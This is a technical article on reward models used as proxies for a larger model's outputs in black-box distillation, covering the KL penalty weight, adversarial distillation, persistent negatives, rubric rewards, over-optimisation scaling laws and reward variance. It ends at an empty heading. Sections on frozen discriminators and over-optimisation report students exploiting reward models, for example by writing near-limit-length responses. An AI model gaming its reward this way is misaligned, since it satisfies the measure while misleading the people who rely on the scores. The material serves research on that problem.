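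These tests compare bodies of text, but a builder can also use them to check the score. By the log-ratio theorem, resampling the comparison responses to each prompt with weights proportional to e^score should reproduce the larger model's distribution. If a two-sample test can distinguish the resampled text from the larger model's real responses, the score is wrong somewhere. The check is practical mainly for short responses, because with long ones a few samples receive nearly all the weight.

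### This model or any polished model?

A high score could mean that a response resembles the larger model's, or only that it resembles the output of a well-trained chat model. In *ReMoDetect* (2024), Lee, Tack and Shin showed how easily a reward model can learn the more general trait. They used an existing reward model with 500 million parameters to score stories by GPT-4 and by people. The model had not been trained to detect machine-written text, but it scored GPT-4's text higher 92.8% of the time. Their explanation is that training on human preferences leads chat models to write text that reward models score above human writing.

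They then trained this reward model further to rank ChatGPT's answers highest, human text partly rewritten by a machine second, and human answers lowest. The table gives the reward model's AUROC on biomedical text from several models.

| Source of the machine-written text | AUROC against human text |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 96.4% |
| GPT-4 | 96.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 97.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 96.3% |
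| Gemini Pro | 86.4% |

Text from Meta's Llama was as easy to separate from human text as text from OpenAI's own models. This is a success for a general detector, but it would be a failure for a proxy of ChatGPT, which should be specific to ChatGPT.

To test specificity directly, a builder can pair the larger model's held-out responses with those of several other strong models and report the reward model's accuracy against each. The other models should include different versions of the larger model, since Gao and colleagues found that models from the same family usually write more similar text than models of similar size. They should also include models from the reward model's own base family, because Fein and colleagues cite earlier evidence that reward models rank text from that family slightly higher.

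A low result can come from the choice of comparison text rather than from errors in the reward model. Suppose three models differ only in how often they use headings, with the comparison model using them in 10% of responses, the larger model in 60% and a rival in 95%. The ideal score then favours headings, so the rival's response beats the larger model's in 67.5% of pairs, counting ties as half. Adding the rival's text to the comparison text would change the ratio and could fix this, but a bigger reward model would not. The known-answer test can distinguish the two causes because it shows whether the scores match the ratio they were supposed to learn.

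Radvand and colleagues test whether one particular model wrote a passage, so they don't have to choose a comparison text. They compute the passage's average negative log-probability per token under that model. As the passage gets longer, this average approaches the model's average uncertainty about the next token if the model wrote the passage, and a different value if a distinguishable source did. They prove that the false positive and false negative rates both fall exponentially with length. A ratio with an unknown constant can't replace the model's actual probabilities in this test, so a builder who only needs to attribute text may be better off without a reward model.

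### A small generator as a rival proxy

A small language model already gives a probability to every response, and its log-probabilities may track the larger model's well enough without a reward model. Speculative decoding, a technique for speeding up large models, provides one measure of how similar the two models are. The small model proposes a token, and the larger model accepts it with probability min(1, t/q), where t is the larger model's probability for that token and q is the small model's. The average acceptance rate at one position is the sum, over all tokens, of the smaller of the two probabilities. If the larger model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 and the small model gives each 0.5, the rate is 0.5 + 0.3, or 80%.

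A high acceptance rate doesn't guarantee accurate log-probabilities for whole responses. If 80% of tokens are accepted, the chance of ten in a row being accepted is about 11%. Rare tokens also hardly affect the rate. If one model gives a token a probability of 0.001 and the other gives it 0.00001, the acceptance rate changes by less than 0.001, but the log ratio of the two models' probabilities for a response containing that token changes by 4.6.

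*Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) is more encouraging. It compares a 37-million-parameter language model with one about twenty times larger and finds that their losses on individual test examples are strongly correlated, though less strongly than in its earlier comparison of models closer in compute. These correlations are measured across different examples, so they don't show that the small model can rank several responses to the same prompt.

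The small generator can also be fine-tuned on the larger model's responses. This uses the same samples as the reward model and produces log-probabilities directly, without comparison text or an unknown constant for each prompt. In a fair trial, the reward model and the fine-tuned generator would have the same number of parameters and train on the same responses. The trial would then compare how well three quantities track log t within prompts: the original small generator's log q, the fine-tuned generator's log-probability, and log q plus the score.

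If the fine-tuned generator does at least as well, there is little reason to train a reward model for this purpose. But a reward model scores the response only once it is complete, which could help with properties that depend on the whole text, such as whether a conclusion follows from the opening. Deng and colleagues improved perplexity by adding a discriminator to a language model, which is some evidence for this advantage.

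## Using the score as a training reward

A student trained on the score alone would do best by always writing the single highest-scoring response to each prompt. Training therefore usually includes a penalty that limits how far the student moves from a reference model. The strength of this penalty determines whether the student copies the larger model or exaggerates how the larger model differs from the comparison text.

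### Why the penalty weight matters

Write π(y) for the student's probability of response y, and suppose the reference model is the same source, q, that supplied the comparison text. For each prompt, training maximises

average score − b × KL(π, q)

where the average is over the student's own responses, KL(π, q) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the student from q, and b is the penalty weight. Combining the two terms gives

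b log Z − b × KL(π, π*), where π*(y) = q(y) × exp(score(y)/b) / Z

Z is the total that makes the probabilities π* add up to 1. It doesn't depend on the student, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the best student is π* itself, which is the reference model with each probability multiplied by exp(score/b) and then renormalised. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses this formula to simulate reinforcement learning by reweighting samples from the reference model.

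If the score is the ideal log ratio, the formula becomes

π*(y) ∝ t(y)^(1/b) × q(y)^(1 − 1/b)

The constant for each prompt is a problem in filtering, but it cancels here. When the weight b is 1, the comparison text also cancels, and the student's distribution exactly matches the larger model's. Other weights give a different distribution, as shown by the two-response example, in which the larger model writes A 80% of the time.

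| Penalty weight b | Student's share of A when q = (0.2, 0.8) | Student's share of A when q = (0.9, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 86% |
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 98.5% | 64% |
| 0.25 | 99.99% | 26% |
| 0.1 | almost 100% | 0.3% |

A strong penalty keeps the student's output distribution between those of the comparison text and the larger model, while a weak one makes it overshoot the larger model's. In the last column, where the score favours B, a student trained with a weak penalty writes B almost every time, although the larger model writes it only a fifth of the time.

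The case b = 1 is familiar from work with open models. *Verifiable On-Policy Distillation* (2026) points out that minimising the student's per-token KL divergence from a teacher is equivalent to maximising log(teacher/reference) under a KL penalty towards the reference. An ideal proxy with b = 1 would give the same objective for a teacher that returns only text, but with one reward per response instead of one per token.

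This exact match requires the reference model and the comparison text to have the same distribution. Suppose the comparison text came from the original student, with q = (0.2, 0.8), but fine-tuning has since moved the student to (0.5, 0.5), and the penalty pulls towards this newer version. At b = 1, the best student now writes A 94% of the time, because the score still rewards the shift towards A that fine-tuning has already made.

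A weak penalty also magnifies the reward model's errors. If the score gap between two responses is wrong by 1, the student's relative probabilities are wrong by a factor of 2.7 at b = 1 and by a factor of about 22,000 at b = 0.1.

### Generative adversarial distillation

Generative adversarial distillation, which Ye and colleagues at Microsoft Research published in November 2025, uses a penalty weight far below 1 and relies on a changing reward model to keep the student on course. They collected GPT-5-Chat's responses to about 200,000 prompts from LMSYS-Chat, a dataset of real conversations with chatbots. Training begins with a warm-up of one pass through this data. The student learns to reproduce GPT-5-Chat's responses by ordinary fine-tuning, while the discriminator learns to score them above the student's. Two adversarial passes follow, and each step has four parts:

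1. The student writes eight responses to each prompt in the batch.
2. The discriminator scores them.
3. The algorithm subtracts the average of the eight scores from each one and divides by their standard deviation. The student then becomes more likely to write responses with positive results and less likely to write the others. This way of computing rewards within a group is called GRPO.
4. The discriminator trains with the preference loss on eight pairs, each containing GPT-5-Chat's response and one of the student's.

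The KL weight is 0.001. Since GRPO divides the scores by their standard deviation, b is roughly 0.001 times that standard deviation, which is tiny for any ordinary spread of scores. If the score were fixed, the formula would predict an extreme overshoot. But the score changes during training, because the discriminator keeps learning from the student's latest responses. If the student ever matched the larger model, the ideal score would be the same for every response and would no longer push the student to change.

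GPT-4o wrote a reference answer to each test prompt and rated both its own answer and the student's from 1 to 10. The score is the student's rating as a percentage of the sum of the two, so 50 means they were rated equally. The table gives scores and average answer lengths in tokens on held-out LMSYS-Chat prompts.

| Model | Score before training | Score after plain fine-tuning | Score after adversarial training | Length after plain fine-tuning | Length after adversarial training |
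|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 | 318 | 438 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 | 320 | 414 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 | 319 | 439 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 | 329 | 372 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 | 320 | 395 |

GPT-5-Chat itself scored 51.7, and its responses averaged 329 tokens. On three other sets of prompts, plain fine-tuning sometimes made the Qwen students worse, while adversarial training improved every student. Human annotators compared three of the adversarially trained students with their fine-tuned and untrained versions. In almost all comparisons, they preferred the adversarially trained student more than half the time and the other version less than 30% of the time.

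#### Quality without a match

The 14-billion-parameter adversarial student scored slightly higher than its teacher, GPT-5-Chat, but its responses were a third longer, averaging 439 tokens against 329. The fine-tuned student scored lower, though its responses were much closer to the teacher's in length, at 319 tokens. The adversarial student's responses were longer still relative to the teacher's on Dolly, a set of instructions written by people. GPT-5-Chat averaged 149 tokens on that set, the fine-tuned student 151 and the adversarial student 263, yet the adversarial student scored higher than the fine-tuned one, 50.4 to 48.2.

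Two models with different average lengths can't have the same output distribution, so the student reached the teacher's judged quality without matching its distribution. Ye and colleagues suggest that adversarial training keeps the student's original lengths while adding the teacher's style. This fits the results on the Vicuna test questions, where the 14-billion-parameter student's average length rose from 475 to 500 tokens, but not those on LMSYS-Chat, where it rose from 322 to 439. The longer answers may also have raised the student's scores from GPT-4o, which was instructed to rate the level of detail. Ye and colleagues also used GPT-4o's scores to choose which checkpoint to report, after excluding those with unacceptable lengths.

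A small student may also be unable to represent the larger model's distribution. In a toy experiment, the teacher was a mixture of several bell curves over ten categories, and the student could form only one bell curve. Fine-tuning spread the student's probability over all the categories, but adversarial training concentrated it on the part of the teacher's distribution that the student could represent. A student trained adversarially may therefore produce good responses but never produce some kinds of response that the teacher often gives.

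#### Changing one part at a time

The next table gives GPT-4o's scores for Qwen2.5 students when Ye and colleagues changed one part of the method. "Others" is the average over the three other sets of prompts.

| Student | Version | LMSYS-Chat | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | Standard method | 48.9 | 47.9 |
| 3B | Cross-entropy instead of the preference loss | 47.9 | 46.4 |
| 3B | 7B discriminator | 47.8 | 46.9 |
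| 3B | Plain fine-tuning | 47.5 | 46.2 |
| 7B | Standard method | 50.8 | 50.0 |
| 7B | 14B discriminator | 50.5 | 49.9 |
| 7B | No student warm-up | 49.7 | 49.7 |
| 7B | No discriminator warm-up | 49.0 | 47.7 |
| 7B | Plain fine-tuning | 49.2 | 48.3 |

Training the discriminator with cross-entropy to classify single responses removed most of the gain over fine-tuning. A likely reason is that part of the training goes toward learning each prompt's overall score level, which GRPO subtracts.

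A discriminator larger than the student did not help, and for the 3-billion-parameter student it lowered the score by about a point. Ye and colleagues conclude that the two models should be evenly matched. The warm-up results support this. Without a warm-up for the student, the discriminator can easily tell the two sources apart, and its scores are then of little use for ranking the student's responses. Without a warm-up for the discriminator, the student did worse than with plain fine-tuning. Ye and colleagues did not test discriminators smaller than the student, so the experiment doesn't show how small one can be.

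*Distillation without the dark* (2026) is a replication by Baseten, a company that sells computing infrastructure for AI. Baseten trained Qwen3-4B on about 20,000 responses from GPT-5.2, and during the adversarial phase it updated only the discriminator's final scoring layer. GPT-4o still preferred the resulting student to one that had only the warm-up, and response length stayed stable. Freezing the rest of the discriminator saves training compute, but scoring a response still requires running a 4-billion-parameter model. Baseten also reports that the student's reward rose steadily, but this is weak evidence of progress because the overall level of the scores can drift upwards even if the student doesn't improve.

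Ye and colleagues also trained Llama students on responses from Qwen2.5-14B, an open model with an incompatible tokenizer. Adversarial training beat fine-tuning in seven of eight comparisons, mostly by small margins. Because this teacher is open, researchers could measure whether the students' distributions became more like the teacher's, but Ye and colleagues reported only judged scores.

### What happens when the reward model is frozen

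Freezing the reward model is simpler and takes less compute than updating it during training. Ye and colleagues fine-tuned a student for one pass, trained a discriminator on that student's responses for two passes, and then used the discriminator as a fixed reward. After about 300 steps, the student was exploiting the reward with responses of up to 1,300 tokens, close to the 1,536-token limit. Training remained stable for thousands of steps when the discriminator kept learning.

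The theorem behind the score helps explain this failure. GPT-5-Chat and the fine-tuned student rarely wrote 1,300-token responses, so the discriminator's training barely constrained how it scores responses of that length. A frozen discriminator can give them high scores by accident, and a very weak penalty does little to stop the student from learning to write them. Updating the discriminator trains it on such responses, labelled as the student's, so it soon learns to score them lower. A stronger penalty might also have prevented the problem with a frozen discriminator, but Ye and colleagues don't report such a run.

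Updating the reward model can also help with ordinary preference data. In *Solving the Inverse Alignment Problem for Efficient RLHF*, Krishna and Sahoo (2024) periodically paused training and fine-tuned the reward model again on the part of a fixed preference dataset that best matched the current student. Their students aligned better and converged faster than students trained with an unadapted reward model. The method requires no new human labels, though this matters less for a proxy.

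#### Over-optimisation and the size of the reward model

The frozen discriminator is an example of over-optimisation, which Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They replaced human judges with a fixed "gold" reward model, trained proxy reward models on its labels, and then optimised against the proxies. As the optimised model moved away from its starting point, the gold score first rose and then fell. The formula they fitted for reinforcement learning is

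gold gain = d × (α − β log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The gain peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). With α = 1 and β = 0.5, for example, the peak is at d = 2.7, a KL divergence of about 7.4, and the whole gain has disappeared by a divergence of about 55. The constants α and β varied regularly with the size of the proxy, but less regularly with the amount of data.

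Aouad and colleagues studied the amount of data in September 2026. A reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the gold labels, and the proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained each proxy on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, had it choose the best of up to 8,192 responses, and recorded the highest gold score it reached as the number of candidates grew. Their theory predicts that the gain is roughly proportional to

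√(smaller of log M and K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the optimisation may use. By this formula, raising M from 600 to 300,000 increases the attainable gain by only about 40%.

The predicted curve fitted the peaks well for all three proxy sizes, so the peaks still grew slowly with data when the proxy was nearly seven times larger. For the smallest proxy, however, a curve in log M fitted about as well as the predicted one. The experiment therefore supports slow growth more strongly than the exact formula.

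The formula also suggests a limit on how far a student should move from its starting point, because beyond a divergence of about log M (about 12 for 200,000 comparisons), further optimisation mostly exploits the proxy's errors. A student that matched the larger model would have a divergence equal to the average log ratio of the larger model's responses, which could easily be 20 or more for long responses. If the formula applies to proxies, training with a single frozen reward model could therefore move the student only part of the way to the larger model. This limit is only a rough guide, because the theory treats the quality of each response as independent of the others, whereas real reward models generalise between similar responses.

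Over-optimisation still occurs when training doesn't use a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested DPO and similar methods and found that the 2022 formula also described how win rates, as judged by GPT-4, changed with d. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length, and correcting for length in training did not stop over-optimisation.

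### Keeping an updated reward model steady

Training can oscillate if the student moves too far between discriminator updates. Suppose that in each round the discriminator becomes ideal for the current student, and the student then moves to the optimum in the formula, with its previous version as the reference. Each round multiplies the student's error in log odds by 1 − 1/b. At b = 2, the share of A in the example rises from 20% to 50%, 67% and 74%, towards 80%. At b = 0.5, it alternates between 20% and 98.5% indefinitely, and with a smaller b the swings grow. Actual training takes one small step per round, which has a similar effect to a large b, but a student can still change faster than its discriminator adapts.

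Measurements published by Ma and colleagues at Meta in September 2026 show some sign of this. They ran generative adversarial distillation and tested the discriminator on the student's newest responses before each of 748 updates. In six of these tests, its accuracy fell below 50%, so it scored the student's responses above GPT-5 Chat's more often than not.

#### Persistent negatives

As a remedy, Ma and colleagues propose drawing half of each discriminator batch from a pool of earlier comparisons. The pool holds the latest 4,096 comparisons, which cover about 16 steps. Each one includes the original prompt and the teacher's response, so an old student response is never paired with the wrong prompt. The old responses train only the discriminator, while the student still learns only from its newest ones. Because old comparisons replace new ones in each batch, training the discriminator takes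 no more compute.

In the two-response example, suppose the current student writes A 20% of the time and the pool contains equal amounts of A and B. The combined comparison text is then 35% A, and the ideal score gap falls from 2.77 to 2.01. With b = 1 and the current student as the reference, the student's next share of A would be 65% instead of 80%, so the pool makes the update smaller.

The score can also keep favouring an output for too long because the pool lags behind the student. If the student already produces A the correct 80% of the time but the pool still contains equal amounts of A and B, the ideal score still favours A by 0.77. This lag should be small if the pool covers only 16 steps.

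Ma and colleagues trained two students with three random seeds each and had three models judge them on four sets of prompts. The table gives the averages over the four sets.

| Student | Judge | Plain fine-tuning | Adversarial distillation | With persistent negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-72B | 48.2 | 48.7 | 49.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3.5-27B | 42.5 | 42.6 | 43.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-3-27B | 43.2 | 45.1 | 47.0 |
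| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-72B | 47.0 | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-27B | 39.2 | 41.6 | 42.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-27B | 41.4 | 43.1 | 45.1 |

The gains over the 2025 method are 1.0 to 2.0 points. Persistent negatives did better in all 24 combinations of student, judge and prompt set, but the combinations share prompts and students, so they are much weaker evidence than 24 independent tests. The original method's advantage over fine-tuning also looks less certain here. For the Qwen student, it is only 0.1 to 0.5 points with the two Qwen judges, compared with 1.6 points on LMSYS-Chat in Ye's experiments.

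One run with the pool had one below-chance test instead of six, and the standard deviation of the discriminator's accuracy was 0.068 instead of 0.087. The student also differed, so the discriminator may not be the only reason the accuracy was steadier.

Ma and colleagues also had the final discriminators from both methods score the same 1,024 responses, eight for each of 128 prompts. The average rank correlation between the two discriminators' scores within a prompt was 0.80. So even with the same teacher and starting point, the choice of comparison text noticeably changed which responses scored highest.

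#### Scores that are too close together

GRPO compares the student's eight responses with each other, but the discriminator learns only to separate them from the teacher's. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (Cui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for a fixed teacher score and a fixed average student score, the preference loss is lowest when all eight student scores are equal. This is compatible with the log-ratio theorem, which gives different responses different scores, because the theorem applies one scoring function to both sources. If the student and the teacher write similar responses, making the student's scores equal also changes the teacher's and raises the loss. The discriminator can equalize the student's scores without raising the loss when the two sources barely overlap.

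Dividing by the standard deviation makes the problem worse because eight nearly equal scores produce advantages as large as eight well-separated ones. When the scores are that close, small errors in them determine which responses the student learns from. In Cui's rerun of generative adversarial distillation with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen student, about 8.5% of groups had a standard deviation below 15% of the overall standard deviation.

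The modified method adds a term to the discriminator's loss that pulls each group's scores towards the spacing of a bell curve, then stretches the larger differences between scores before GRPO uses them. With GPT-5 as the teacher and Qwen2.5-72B as the judge, the student's score on LMSYS-Chat rose from 48.4 to 50.2. A 1-billion-parameter Llama student scored 42.6 with the original method, which was below the 43.0 it scored with plain fine-tuning, and 44.7 with the modified method.

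However, this change makes the score a worse proxy, because the added term pulls the scores in every group towards the same spread, whether the true log ratios of the responses are nearly equal or far apart. Anyone who also wants to estimate probabilities from the score should leave the term out.

### Matching the spread of scores

Training can move the student's scores towards those that the preferred responses receive, rather than as high as possible. The only experiment of this kind is in kalomaze's informal blog post *Reinforcement Learning for Knowledge Awareness*, about training Qwen3-8B to admit when it doesn't recognise a name.

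The training prompts asked about real and invented researchers. For invented researchers, the preferred responses expressed doubt and the rejected ones made up facts. For real researchers, the preferred responses answered confidently and the rejected ones claimed ignorance. The reward model was a frozen Qwen3-8B with a single trained layer of about 16 million parameters, and it ordered all the reported pairs correctly.

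In the first attempt, the student maximised the score and became more likely to deny knowing real people. The second attempt rewarded it for matching the spread of the preferred responses' scores, and also balanced the numbers of real and invented names. The student then learned to question the invented names while still answering about real ones, and its outputs became slightly more varied. Because the second attempt made both changes at once, the experiment can't show how much the new reward contributed.

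The idea suits a proxy well in theory. In the two-response example, 80% of the larger model's responses receive A's score and 20% receive B's. A student that maximises the score without a penalty writes only A, but one that reproduces this spread of scores writes A 80% of the time. The penalty weight doesn't have to be exactly 1, and the gaps between scores can be wrong, as long as every response to the prompt has a different score. If many responses share a score, the student only has to match their combined frequency. With the heading detector, for example, it would learn only to use headings as often as the larger model does.

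The reward has to depend on a group of responses, because rewarding each response for scoring close to the average would pull all the scores towards it. The builder also needs many responses from the larger model to each prompt, because each prompt has its own unknown constant and pooling prompts would mix these constants.

### Training without a discriminator

*SODA* trains the student on preference pairs, without a discriminator or reinforcement learning. The untrained student answers every prompt once, and each pair has its answer as the rejected response and GPT-5-Chat's as the preferred one. After a short fine-tuning on GPT-5-Chat's responses, the student trains on the pairs with DPO. Across four students and four sets of prompts, *SODA* matched or beat generative adversarial distillation in 15 of 16 cases. It also trained ten times faster and used 27% less peak memory.

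For matching a distribution, however, SODA has the mismatch described earlier. Its comparison text comes from the original student, but its reference is the fine-tuned student, so the ideal result overshoots the target distribution even at a weight of 1. SODA also doesn't produce a separate reward model that the builder could use for filtering or measurement.

Other methods use the larger model, or teacher, to assess the student's responses directly. In on-policy verbal distillation, the teacher gives each response a score in words. Cui and colleagues note that this requires querying the teacher throughout training, whereas a discriminator can reuse teacher responses collected once.

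In *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) compute the reward from rubrics. For each prompt, the teacher compares four of its own responses with eight from the student and writes 4 to 12 weighted criteria describing what the student's responses lack. It then checks each student response against every criterion, without seeing who wrote the response. The reward is the weighted share of criteria met. With 32 prompts per step, the teacher makes about 1,000 to 3,000 checks per step.

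They compared these methods using GPT-5.2 as the teacher and Qwen3-4B as the student. The table shows the percentage of problems solved in two mathematics competitions and the score on IFEval, which tests instruction following.

| Method | AIME 2024 | HMMT November 2025 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.2 | 7.1 | 85.2 |
| Generative adversarial distillation | 27.5 | 14.1 | 85.1 |
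| Verbal scores | 61.6 | 37.9 | 84.2 |
| Teacher as a simple judge | 62.5 | 38.8 | 84.4 |
| Rubrics | 65.0 | 41.7 | 85.3 |

Adversarial distillation improves results on competition mathematics only a little, while all three methods that query the teacher improve them a lot. A discriminator that starts as a copy of a 4-billion-parameter student probably can't check solutions that the student can't find, though GPT-5.2 can check many of them. The discriminator may reward the teacher's style instead.

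A better proxy might not close this gap. In a second experiment, Hong and colleagues used an open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, as the teacher, so they could also train a student on the teacher's exact token probabilities. A perfect proxy with b = 1 would allow roughly the same training. The student's average over four competition tests rose from 15.6% to 32.8%, but rubrics written from the same teacher's text raised it to 45.9%.

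The rubric reward separated correct from incorrect solutions to the AIME problems with an AUROC of 0.90. The teacher's log-likelihood had an AUROC of 0.35, which is worse than guessing. Length may contribute to the log-likelihood's low AUROC, because longer solutions have lower total probabilities. But on problems like these, a reward model that tracked the teacher's distribution perfectly could give higher scores to wrong answers than to right ones.

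## What preference loss says about downstream quality

A lower preference loss improves the final product only if the score has become a better estimate of the larger model's distribution and text closer to that distribution makes a better product. Either condition can fail while the other holds.

The earlier example with formal and correct responses shows both failures. Suppose someone draws four responses from the comparison source, which is right half the time, and keeps the highest-scoring one, breaking ties at random.

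| What the reward model detects | Preference loss | Chance that the chosen response is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 0.693 | 50% |
| Correctness only | 0.597 | 94% |
| Style only | 0.358 | 50% |
| Both (a perfect proxy) | 0.313 | 70% |

Learning to detect style cuts the loss almost in half without increasing the number of correct answers chosen. The perfect proxy chooses more correct answers, but it ranks a formal wrong answer above an informal right one because the two sources differ more in style than in correctness. The reward model that detects only correctness is a poor proxy, with nearly twice the perfect proxy's loss, but it chooses correct answers most often.

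### From a lower loss to a better estimate

On a fixed set of test pairs, the loss floor stays the same, so any fall in the loss is a fall in the excess loss. When the gaps between scores are small, an error of e in the predicted gap adds about e²/8 to the loss on that pair. The mean squared difference between two independent draws is twice their variance, so the average excess loss is about a quarter of the variance of the errors in the scores. An excess loss of 0.01 therefore means that scores are typically wrong by about 0.2, and the estimated ratios by about 22%, apart from the constant for each prompt.

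This average covers only the test pairs, and a student in training may write responses that are rare among them. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem in terms of regret, the amount by which a trained policy's true reward falls short of the best possible. A sufficiently low error on the data guarantees low regret. But for any fixed error above zero, there are data distributions on which a reward model has that error and still leads to a policy with high regret. A penalty for moving away from a reference model doesn't remove the problem in general. The theorem concerns learned rewards of any kind, so applying it to a proxy means treating the true log ratio as the true reward.

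Suppose, for example, that the larger model and the comparison source have the same distribution, so the ideal score is the same for every response. Suppose also that 0.1% of their responses are odd, such as a page of repeated headings, and the reward model scores these 10 points higher than the rest. Its excess loss is only about 0.009, but a student trained to the optimum with a penalty weight of 1 would write odd responses 96% of the time. If odd responses made up 0.001% of the total and scored 15 points too high, the excess loss would be 0.00014 and the student would write them 97% of the time. At that rate, a test set of a few thousand pairs would probably contain no odd responses.

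Training may stop long before the student reaches this optimum. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) proves for a simplified student that wrong rewards on a response have almost no effect on training for a limited time if the response is improbable enough at the start. The maximum initial probability for which this holds shrinks exponentially as training gets longer. This is compatible with the worst-case result above because it describes only the early part of training. Errors on rare responses are therefore most dangerous in long runs with a weak penalty, such as Ye and colleagues' run with a frozen discriminator.

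### Reward variance

Preference loss and accuracy do not measure how far apart a reward model scores the student's own responses to a prompt. Reward variance measures this as the variance of those scores, which equals half the average squared difference between two of them.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that low variance in a reward model's scores slows policy-gradient training, the family of methods that includes GRPO. With everything else fixed, the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to the variance to the power of −1/3, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises this minimum tenfold. The bound applies to the true reward as well as to the score used in training. A reward model can order every response correctly and still make training slow if it gives nearly equal scores to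 all the responses the model being trained is likely to produce.

They tested this on a student with 2.8 billion parameters from the Pythia family. An existing reward model, ArmoRM, supplied the true reward in place of human judgement. They trained five reward models on its labels and varied the share of training pairs that were on-policy, meaning that the student had written both responses. The other pairs were off-policy, with responses from the UltraFeedback dataset. They made a sixth reward model by shrinking the gaps between ArmoRM's scores without changing their order. They put all the scores on a common scale, since doubling every score would otherwise quadruple the variance.

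| Reward model | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% on-policy pairs | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% on-policy pairs | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% on-policy pairs | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| No on-policy pairs | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

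After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with on-policy accuracy and −0.51 with off-policy accuracy. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. Training on the squeezed reward model raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate models. For roughly the first two passes, training on an imperfect reward model could work better than training on ArmoRM's own scores, although the true reward then levelled off sooner and sometimes fell.

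These correlations come from five trained reward models and an artificial one, the squeezed model. Variance and on-policy accuracy rank the five trained models identically, so only the squeezed model separates the two measures. The experiment is good evidence that accuracy alone isn't enough, but weaker evidence that variance is more informative than on-policy accuracy for comparing ordinary reward models.

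High variance isn't sufficient either. In a second experiment with publicly available reward models, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every student and produced the largest gains in its own score, but it was too inaccurate for those gains to carry over to the true reward. The best reward model also differed between students.

Applying these findings to distribution proxies is an inference, because the reward models behind them learned preferences. When the two sources are similar, the variance of the ideal score is about four times the difference between 0.693 and the loss floor, or about 0.05 for the earlier example with a floor of 0.680. Even a perfect proxy would therefore give only a weak training signal to a student that already resembles the larger model. Switching to comparison text that is easier to separate lowers the loss and raises the variance, so faster training afterwards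 wouldn't show that the reward model had improved. Errors in the score also add variance, which the known-answer test can separate from the variance of the true log ratio.

### Choosing responses and training on them

Best-of-N selection uses only the order of the scores, so their variance should matter less. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N. Accuracy also predicts best-of-N results well in practice, at least when the reward models differ widely in quality.

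In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of 1,865 prompts. In five of its six subject areas, the reward model has to pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. They then had 113 reward models choose among 16 responses from Tülu 3 8B SFT on seven other tests, covering subjects such as mathematics, coding and factual questions. The reward models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with their average results on those tests.

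The generator was a deliberately weak model. Stronger models got so many of their 16 responses right that the choice of reward model made little difference, and results on the seven tests no longer correlated even with each other. The 0.87 figure may therefore be too high for a builder who selects from a strong model's responses.

Malik and colleagues also used 17 of the reward models to train the same Tülu model by reinforcement learning. The model averaged 54.1 on nine tests before this training. The table groups the reward models by whether they came from the Tülu line and whether they had been trained on the kind of prompts used for that model.

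| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 result | Result after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu line, matching prompts | 9 | 49.8 to 68.7 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Tülu line, deliberately poor | 3 | 6.1 to 42.0 | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Tülu line, other prompts | 2 | 65.6 to 66.7 | 49.2 to 50.0 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
| Llama Instruct line | 3 | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |

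The benchmark identified the very poor reward models but did not usefully distinguish among the nine in the first row. Among those nine, a 19-point difference in benchmark score corresponded to a difference of about one point after training, in no consistent direction. The three Llama Instruct reward models had the highest benchmark scores and the best results in best-of-16 selection, yet the student trained on them gained at most 2.3 points.

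Both lines come from the same Llama 3.1 8B base model, so different fine-tuning was enough to cause the problem. This favours starting a proxy reward model from a copy of the student, as Ye and colleagues did. The evidence is thin because only three reward models came from the other line. Low reward variance might explain their poor results, but Malik and colleagues don't report variances for these runs.

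Benchmarks also differ in how closely they match the way people use a reward model's scores. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng et al., 2025) includes a test in which the reward model has to rank one good response above several worse ones. Results on this test tracked performance in best-of-N selection better than pairwise accuracy did. The test is also harder than comparing pairs. On helpfulness, Eurus-RM-7B ordered 82% of the pairs correctly but ranked the best response above all the others only 68% of the time.

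#### A test with human votes

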